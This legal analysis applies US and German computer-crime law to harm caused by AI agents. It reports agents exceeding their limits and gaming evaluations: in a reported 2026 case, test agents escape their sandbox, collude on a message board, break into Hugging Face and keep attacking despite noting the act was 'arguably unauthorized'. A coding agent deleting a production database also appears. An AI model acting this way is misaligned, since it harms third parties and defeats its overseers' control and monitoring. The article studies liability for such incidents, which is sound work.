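# Computer sabotage and hacking laws applied to damage by misaligned AI

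## Why does it matter whether damage comes from malice or from a badly set goal?

Computer-damage offences are the crimes of breaking into other people's computer systems or altering or destroying what is on them. The main US federal law against them is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. section 1030. In Germany, section 303b of the *Criminal Code* (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB) makes computer sabotage an offence. Legislators wrote both laws for people who act intentionally, such as an intruder who uses a stolen password or a dismissed administrator who wipes a server before leaving.

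An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or visiting websites. It can destroy data even though neither its developer (who builds or trains it) nor its operator (who runs it) wanted anything destroyed. The victim loses the data whether or not anyone intended it, but a conviction for a serious crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. In such a case, it may be hard to find anyone who had that state of mind. The 2026 intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, made this legal question a practical one.

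### How a badly set goal does damage

In an invented case, the backup example, a hosting company stores files for business customers. It buys an AI agent from a developer, gives it lawful access to the customers' storage and sets it one goal, "cut storage cost". The staff expect it to compress files and move old ones to cheaper disks. The agent does some of that, but it also deletes several thousand large archives that nobody has opened for a year. This lowers the bill, but the archives were the customers' only backups.

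Nothing malfunctioned here. The agent pursued its goal and did so rather well. The trouble lay in the goal, which was mis-specified: it failed to say what the people who set it wanted, so that pursuing it well could do harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed training targets, gives a formal version. Write *r\** for the true objective, which nobody ever writes down in full, and *r̃* for the proxy, the score that training actually uses. The proxy is mis-specified whenever it fails to keep the order in which *r\** ranks the possible results. The hosting company's staff would rank "all files intact, bill a little lower" above "backups gone, bill much lower". A score that counts only the bill reverses the two. An optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest, will then pick the second, and the loss of the backups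 is a by-product with no weight in the score at all, for or against. (The survey is about scores used in training. An agent on the market does not simply maximise a sentence that its operator types in, and it may have learned some caution on the way, but the same gap can open between the sentence and the wish behind it.)

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a larger case. A power company has a coding agent maintain its grid software, and scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages become less frequent until a major one occurs. An agent acting at random could hardly do any of this, since even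 getting a code change accepted takes skill. The paper attributes the risk to "competence rather than incompetence".

They also try to measure how much a designer would have to spell out. Their main theorem sets a minimum on how many bits of information about the designer's real wishes a goal must contain for a very capable agent pursuing it to stay above a chosen safety threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes get rarer among all possible outcomes. The second is one divided by the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims at. This factor is included because a list of safe outcomes is useless if the agent can reach none of them. For the coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the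 agent finds the best available strategy and that learning the value of one outcome teaches it nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between them. Real agents are weaker and real preferences more regular, so these figures should not be read as forecasts.

A designer can usually fix a particular failure once somebody has spotted it, but cannot list every possible failure beforehand. This matters to a court because the person who set the goal may not have foreseen the specific harm, but can hardly claim to be unaware that loosely worded goals go wrong.

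### Attack, unwanted aim, breakdown

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, sort the ways AI can do harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it against critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, it causes harm without knowing that it will: an agent running a power grid is unaware that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. (Their fourth group, structural risks, concerns harm from the interplay of many people and systems and matters little here.)

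If the archives in the backup example had names like "only_copy_do_not_delete" and the agent deleted them regardless, it looks like misalignment. If nothing in the storage showed that they should be kept, it looks more like a mistake. Shah and colleagues concede that their groups overlap and that they use a very broad notion of what it means for a system to "know" something. In a wider and simpler sense, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer or operator did not want, whatever it knows. That sense covers the hosting company's agent in both versions of the example. It does not cover ordinary software that breaks, such as a clean-up script with a typo in a folder name, because the script has no aim beyond the commands somebody wrote.

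A prosecutor cares most about whether the damage came from misuse, meaning that a person wanted it and used the AI system as a tool like any other. If nobody wanted the damage, the prosecutor has to look for some lesser fault in the people who built the system or set it running.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into an act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). A failure to act can count as the act only in limited circumstances. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, it counts only if the offence expressly covers it or the person had a legal duty to act. Section 13 of the German Criminal Code has a similar rule.

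Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code divides the mental element of a crime into four grades. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters addressed these grades mainly to legislatures, to replace older words such as "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. The Code has no legal force by itself, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states with culpability provisions that it influenced. The CFAA is a federal statute with its own wording, but the four grades are still the most convenient way to compare its mental-state requirements. Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no proof of a guilty state of mind.

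German law starts from two categories, intent and negligence. The code defines neither. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, an article about a fatal street race in Berlin, set out the forms that courts and scholars use. Here they stand beside the American grades, each as it applies to a harmful result:

| Model Penal Code | Definition | Nearest German form | Definition |
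|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Intent in the first degree (*Absicht*) | Bringing about the result is the main aim |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Intent in the second degree (*direkter Vorsatz*) | The person knows or foresees that the result will almost certainly follow |
| Recklessness (upper part) | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | Conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) | The person seriously considers the result possible and accepts it |
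| Recklessness (lower part) | The same definition | Conscious negligence (*bewusste Fahrlässigkeit*) | The person sees the possibility but trusts that the result will not happen |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | Unconscious negligence | The person fails to take the necessary care and does not see the risk |
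| Strict ("absolute") liability | No state of mind required; only for minor violations and for offences outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant it | None | Section 15 of the German code recognises only intent and negligence |

Recklessness takes up two rows because it has no exact German counterpart. The American definition turns on awareness of the risk and leaves out the person's attitude to it. German lawyers need the attitude, and they cut the same territory in two: someone who accepts the result has acted with intent, and someone who trusts in a happy ending has been negligent. Duff (2019), in *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, thinks the Germans are on to something, since recklessness as Anglo-American lawyers define it lumps together people whose fault differs in kind. Others envy the American solution, which spares the court an inquiry into attitudes that are hard to prove.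 According to Davaanyam and colleagues, several German scholars have long wanted a similar category, and the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Rücksichtslosigkeit* is a project on exactly that. (German law does have a term, *Leichtfertigkeit*, that sounds like recklessness in translation. It means an especially bad lapse of care.)

The split has a large practical effect when a statute doesn't specify a mental element. Under the Model Penal Code, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is then enough. Section 15 of the German code requires intent, and negligence is punishable only where the statute expressly provides for it. Under such a statute, someone who saw a serious risk but honestly and wrongly trusted that all would be well can be guilty in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, but is not guilty in Germany.

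### Who knew what

In the backup example, the relevant knowledge was split among several parties. The customers knew that the archives were their only backups but had no reason to mention it. The hosting company's staff knew that the agent could delete files and that business customers keep backups, but they did not know that these archives were the last copies, and they did not expect deletions. The developer knew, like everyone in the field, that agents with loosely defined goals sometimes achieve them in unwanted ways, but had never heard of this goal or these customers. The agent had the files' names, sizes and dates, and whether having that information can count as a guilty mind is a separate question.

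The company's staff did not cause the loss purposely, because they wanted a smaller bill, or knowingly, because nobody thought the loss practically certain. Nor were they reckless, since recklessness requires actually seeing the risk, and on these facts nobody did. Negligence is arguable, because a careful operator would perhaps have withheld the power to delete or made the agent ask first. But the Model Penal Code requires a *gross* deviation from reasonable care, which is more than an ordinary slip.

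Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution must prove the required state of mind separately for each material element of the offence. If the staff had told the agent to clear out junk files, deletion would have been their purpose, and the dispute would be over whether they knew that some of the files were not junk. Section 16 of the German Criminal Code has much the same effect. A person who is unaware of a fact that belongs to the offence lacks intent, but can still be liable for negligence.

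In the variant, the company tried the agent on a small part of its storage before the full run, and the agent deleted files that customers were using every day. An engineer restored them from the company's own copies and wrote a report. The company then started the full run with the same goal and the same access, and the agent deleted the backups.

This time somebody had seen the risk. If the manager who started the full run had read the report, there is a serious case for recklessness, and saving money on disks is a weak justification for taking the risk. The defence might answer that losing live data and losing backups are different risks, but that seems unconvincing if the offence covers damage to data in general. The manager still did not know, in the strict sense, that data would be lost, because one bad trial does not make a second loss practically certain. In Germany the case would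 depend on the manager's attitude. Accepting that the loss might happen again is conditional intent, while trusting that it would not is conscious negligence. Duttge's *Recklessness statt dolus eventualis?* cites the common view that this boundary is among the hardest and most disputed questions in criminal law.

Suppose the manager had added "do not delete live data" to the goal. This is the kind of patch Marklund and colleagues have in mind. It guards against a failure somebody has already seen, but it would not protect the backups. It would probably still help the manager in court, as evidence that the manager believed the problem was over.

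Something close to the backup example has happened. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an account by Jeremy Crane, whose start-up PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Crane wrote that in April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, causing a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the backups were on the same volume as the live data and Railway's interface let one call delete both without asking for confirmation. This is one party's version, and PocketOS was the operator as well as a victim. Publicity about such incidents still affects the next operator's legal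 position on negligence, because it raises what a reasonable person should know. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that this operator was actually aware of the risk.

### Criminal proof and civil proof

A criminal court can convict only if both the act and the state of mind are proved beyond reasonable doubt. This can be difficult in computer cases even without AI. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, describes a British teenager, on trial for a denial-of-service attack, who claimed that a malicious program had taken over his computer, launched the attack and then erased itself. The defence succeeded even though nobody could find the program.

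Suppose the jurors in the variant think it about 70 per cent likely that the manager had read the engineer's report. They must acquit on a charge that requires recklessness. In an American civil case, the usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so 70 per cent would be enough.

A civil court will often not need to know what the manager had read. As Kingston summarises it, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury that the breach caused. The breach depends on the defendant's conduct, and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, tests it by asking whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant left out. Her example is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour told him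 repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. The court measured him against a reasonable person, and his own opinion of the risk was no defence. Section 276 of the German Civil Code sets a similar standard, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take the care that ordinary dealings require.

By that measure, the hosting company may be liable even in the first version of the story, where nobody there suspected anything. A customer's lawyer can point to easy precautions, such as a confirmation step before any deletion or a month's delay before it becomes final. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares several legal systems and finds that foreseeability limits civil liability in all of them, to some extent even where the claimant need not prove fault. It also argues that some machine-learning systems can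 do harm that is unforeseeable in the legal sense. That defence is weak for lost files, however. The company may not have foreseen how its agent would cut the bill, but about the first risk a careful person would think of is that a program with the power to delete might delete the wrong thing.

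## What happened in the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and what did the developers know?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test, so it was both developer and operator. This makes the case simpler than the backup example, where a court would have to look at two companies. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

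### The intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck reached the internet, which the test did not allow. They also left each other messages on an improvised board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. They then began to look for help in other people's systems. Agents running an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

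According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents found exposed Hugging Face login credentials on Friday 10 July, ran their own code on the company's servers on the 11th and spread through several of its server clusters on the 12th. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder moving through its systems "over a weekend". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, gives the duration as "roughly two-and-a-half days". A statement from the same office gives it as "more than two days", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. These accounts probably differ slightly because they use different start and end points. Under all of them, somebody had time to notice and stop the test.

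METR, a research organisation that studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. California's complaint gives the same figure for agents on the board, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face's log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events.

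The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and took several credentials, which OpenAI says included some for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. The harm was mostly unauthorised access, copying and the cost of cleaning up. As far as anyone has reported, the agents destroyed little, unlike in the case of the lost backups. This difference will matter for any offence that requires damage to data.

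Besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's (2026) update to its first disclosure. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

### What the agents were after

All the evidence suggests that the models broke in to solve the test, ExploitGym. In July OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it and said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

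According to the August account, most of the agents already had the right flag because they had found a way to cheat. But some had read public material about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. So they kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, and the intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. METR similarly concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

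This is a mis-specified goal of the kind described earlier, and it harmed a real victim. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack inside a closed environment, but the score rewarded the answer no matter how the agent got it. Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that during one of the runs that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them.

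Some agents recorded doubts as they worked. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board and treated that as permission. A few refused to take part. In the scheme of Shah and colleagues, the conduct of the agents that went ahead looks more like misalignment than a mistake because they had the relevant facts, but this does not show that any human had those facts.

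### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

For the test, OpenAI chose to switch off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking, so that it could measure their full hacking ability. That is a legitimate reason, because the test would measure very little if the models refused to hack.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, however. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and flag trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Alerting staff does not make an agent worse at its task, so it is hard to see what the tests gained from leaving the monitors out. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company also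 admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important.

There had been signs since May. OpenAI's timeline runs as follows:

- On 12 May, an agent left the first note for other agents.
- On 26 May, an agent reached the internet against the rules of its environment.
- On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights in an internal software service.
- On 4 July, their activity knocked that service out.
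- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
- On 8 July, the day the timeline marks the service as rebuilt, agents were back on the internet.

A lawyer has to distinguish when an agent acted from when a person learned of it, because OpenAI pieced much of this together afterwards. Two entries clearly involve human knowledge. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the security team dealt with the outage and its causes. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant.

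This is close to the variant of the backup example in which a trial run had gone wrong and an engineer had written a report. Recklessness there depended on whether the manager who started the full run had read the report, and here it would depend on what the person who let the tests resume had heard about the events of late May. If that person knew that agents had already got out onto the internet, and restarted a hacking test with no monitoring, there is a serious case that they were reckless. If the knowledge stayed within the team that had it, each individual may have been no more than careless. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which concerns staff must escalate and who may approve a restart, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

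It also helps the defence that OpenAI had tested the closed environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Having seen an agent reach the internet, OpenAI would not necessarily have foreseen that hundreds of them would break into another company. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have led to an earlier response. That qualification would help somewhat in court, where the test is what one could have foreseen at the time.

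The public has little beyond OpenAI's own account of what people at the company knew in May and June. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose models were behind it. According to OpenAI, an alert about unusual use of credentials started an internal investigation on 19 July. The investigation led to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly identified itself as the models' developer on 21 July. Its agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

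There are other accounts of the discovery. In its July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with finding the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. Willison (2026) gives another account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In this account, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that they had already been revoked, and so realised that it was responsible. These accounts may be consistent if OpenAI first noticed something odd in its own systems and understood it only after talking to Hugging Face.

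The differences between the accounts hardly matter to whether OpenAI intended the break-in. In every account, OpenAI learned of it days after it happened, and a company cannot intend a particular intrusion it is unaware of unless it planned or accepted it beforehand. The differences matter more to whether OpenAI took enough care, because if it learned from the victim what its agents had done, it was not monitoring them very closely.

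### What California alleges

California's complaint rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff has reason to believe but has not yet proved. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. By mid-November no court had ruled on these allegations.

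California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta using the figure more loosely, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One incident in the complaint concerns Australian government websites in June.

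Even if the figure of 80 cases is right, it proves little by itself about what OpenAI knew in early July. That depends on how many of the cases came before the attack and had been noticed by then. If thirty escapes had been known by the end of June, it would be very hard to call the next one a surprise, but cases that investigators first found in old logs in August show only that the risk existed.

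According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" models without the necessary safeguards. This wording alleges that the company knew about its own conduct, not that it knew its agents would break into Hugging Face. Only knowledge that the agents would do so would put OpenAI in one of the more culpable mental states.

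OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the big AI laboratories have found. In the same statement, which the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also carries, he listed what the company had done since, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. His objection may have some force as a plea for fair treatment, but it could also hurt OpenAI's defence on foreseeability, because a careful laboratory plans for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

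### Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

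Anthropic's models were told, wrongly, that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat every system they could reach as part of the exercise. That makes Anthropic's case closer to a mistake than OpenAI's, where agents noted that their target was an outside company and continued. The contrast between the people involved is smaller, because nobody at either company seems to have wanted a break-in. At Anthropic, the possible fault is that a faulty set-up went unnoticed for months, which is a typical question of negligence. At OpenAI, the warnings are also relevant.

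Meta, too, has said that its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been, as NPR reports.

### What a rate of 8 per cent tells the next operator

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents took actions on the internet that nobody had approved in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Such actions can be harmless, so this is not a rate of break-ins. Because the sample is small, statistical uncertainty alone means the true rate could be between about 4 and 14 per cent, and the rate for a different model or a more tightly controlled set-up could fall outside that range.

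For an operator, though, the number of runs matters as much as the rate. If each run carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in *n* runs is 1 − (112/122)ⁿ, or about 57 per cent for ten runs and almost 99 per cent for fifty. An operator who starts a single run cannot be said to know that the agent will overstep, but one who starts thousands can be practically certain that some of them will, without knowing which ones or what the agent will do. It is doubtful that this general certainty could ever count as knowledge of a particular break-in, but it is strong evidence that overstepping was foreseeable. An operator who has read the figure and takes no precautions is at least aware of a risk.

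This evidence is of limited use against an operator that ran agents in June 2026. Unless it had warnings of its own, it could still argue that a break-in of this kind was unheard of. After the July disclosures and the 26 August report, that argument is much weaker for anyone in the business, and weakest for OpenAI. The table sorts the facts of the Hugging Face case by the kind of fault they are relevant to.

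| Kind of fault | Facts that point towards it | Facts that point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to break in | OpenAI deliberately set its models a hacking test with reduced safeguards | OpenAI says no human directed the attack; the agents were trying to pass a test; OpenAI learned of the intrusion days later |
| Recklessness | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May; tests resumed after the security incident of 5 July; California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and ignored or missed signs of escape | OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know of the message board; the security team had closed a known weakness; the agents used flaws nobody had known about |
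| Lack of care | OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on these tests; it admits that early signals should have led to an earlier response; California alleges over 80 losses of control | OpenAI had tested the closed environment; its admission relies on hindsight; the dates of most of the 80 alleged cases are not public |

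## Whose act and whose intent does the law look at?

On 30 September 2026, at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI that summer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ohm thought the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

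He has a point on the facts. An employee who noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and then attacked it, would have given prosecutors written evidence of most of the mental state the crime requires. American law would usually hold OpenAI responsible for the employee's crime as well. But both conclusions depend on the attacker being a person, which an AI agent is not.

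The CFAA punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. In August, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, read that word as covering people and organisations such as companies, and called an AI shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, writes that in law an AI agent lacks personhood, the capacity to act and a guilty mind. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI. The agents' written doubts are therefore evidence of how the software behaved, but they don't count as anyone's confession.

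Part of Ohm's argument still holds. The replacement shows that only a human state of mind is missing, since somebody's computers did enter Hugging Face's servers and take credentials. It also exposes an awkward incentive, because a company answers for crimes its staff commit for its benefit, but perhaps not for the same conduct by its software. That is a good reason for a legislature to act, but a weak one for a criminal court to stretch an existing statute, because courts must not punish people for conduct the law did not clearly cover. Ohm himself told the senators that existing laws may offer some options, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Any criminal case under those laws would still need a human being or a company as the defendant.

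### Who enters the website: Amazon v. Perplexity

The case in which Smith wrote his opinion is the closest American courts have come to the question of who is acting when an AI agent acts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. Perplexity did not, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

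On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she held the customer's consent could not replace Amazon's. According to Mondaq, she relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a firm that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A critic quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, called her decision "a shockingly poor effort".

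The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Before considering whether the access was authorised, where Chesney had started, Smith asked who had accessed anything. He concluded that the user had, with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots and sent instructions, and that alone was not access. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. He also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

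Amazon asked for a rehearing. It believes website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents, according to MLex's summary (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The holding is narrow because it concerns only Amazon's chances of success, and the lawsuit continues. Smith left open tort claims and the question of what would follow if a developer controlled its agent so closely that the developer itself gained entry. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray conclude that a system's architecture may be critical, particularly whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers.

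In the backup example, the ruling tends to protect the developer, because the hosting company gave the agent its task and its access. It protects OpenAI much less, because there was no customer between OpenAI and the agents. If software is only ever somebody's tool, the agents were most obviously OpenAI's. But a Comet user sends the Assistant to Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI sent an agent to Hugging Face. Smith did not have to decide whether a person "intentionally accesses" a computer when a tool goes there without being told to.

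That question may reach a court soon. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026. Liu reports that the group alleges OpenAI violated the state's computer-access law in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The Californian statute also covers a person who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed. This wording fits an AI agent acting without direction better than the federal wording does, but the requirement that the person act "knowingly" remains an obstacle to liability.

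### Tools and innocent agents

When someone commits a crime through a machine, the law has long treated the machine as that person's tool. Someone who sends a remote-controlled drone through a window has broken the window, and a hacker who releases a disk-wiping program has wiped the disks, even if the program runs while the hacker sleeps. To determine intent, the court looks at what the user wanted or expected when starting the machine.

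Common-law countries also have the doctrine of the innocent agent, which covers crimes committed through someone who cannot be guilty. A man who gets a small child to carry stolen goods out of a shop is himself the thief. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar whose models of AI crime Kingston sets out, applies this doctrine to software by comparing an AI system to a child, a mentally incapacitated person or an animal. He treats the programmer or user who instructed the system as the perpetrator. Kingston's example is an owner who orders a dog to attack somebody.

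The comparison works when someone gives the order. In the backup example nobody ordered the deletion, so there is an innocent agent but no guilty principal. OpenAI did order its agents to hack, but it meant them to attack its own test systems, which it was free to do. A dog handler who sets a dog on a padded trainer has likewise not ordered it to bite a passer-by. He may have been reckless about the passer-by, but whether recklessness is enough to make him guilty depends on the offence.

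Krook describes a case in which an AI agent directs an innocent human, reversing the usual roles. AI agents can already hire people through online job platforms, including RentAHuman, which exists for that purpose. Suppose a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the AI agent pays a courier to deliver something that, unknown to the courier, is part of a fraud. The courier is the innocent agent, so the doctrine would have the court look for the person behind the courier, but only software gave the courier instructions.

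German law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Section 25 of the Criminal Code distinguishes committing an offence oneself (direct perpetration) from committing it "through another" (indirect perpetration, *mittelbare Täterschaft*). Teichmann (2026) argues in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme* against placing AI agents in the second category. His main subject is deliberate attackers who use botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but his reasoning also applies to AI agents.

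"Another", he argues, means another human being. Indirect perpetration makes the person behind an act liable because he exploits some deficit in the person who carries it out, such as a mistake, a lack of criminal capacity or fear of a threat. A program has no such deficit, because it can't be mistaken or coerced in the legal sense and is not subject to the law's commands. A caller who tricks an employee into running a script that deletes data acts through another, whereas the controller of a botnet uses a tool and commits the offence directly. Treating machines as "another" would extend the statute by analogy rather than interpret it, which Article 103(2) of the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

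The choice of label matters less than it might seem, because direct perpetration of an intentional offence still requires intent. For code that runs on its own after release, Teichmann asks whether the person set the danger in motion as planned and at least accepted the result, as conditional intent requires. He also asks whether the result realised the danger that person created or came from an atypical course of events (*objektive Zurechnung*, or objective attribution, in German law). If a program escalates by itself, the result may fall outside its user's intent, leaving only offences that can be committed negligently.

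In the backup example, deleting the wrong data is a typical danger of an agent that can delete files, so a court would probably attribute the loss to the staff. The case against them would still fail on intent, because they neither wanted nor accepted the loss.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks repeated incidents can establish the missing knowledge. In his view, the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could, but nobody can say that after the second, third or fourth incident. This is persuasive as an argument about awareness of risk, but it does not establish knowledge in the strict sense, at least for a single run. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to a CFAA charge for these incidents under the current statute.

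### Employees and what a company knows

Ohm's replacement is powerful mainly because of how American law treats companies. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is criminally liable for an offence that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909 in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. The company can be liable even if its directors did not know about the offence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction even though the purchasing agent had disobeyed his instructions.

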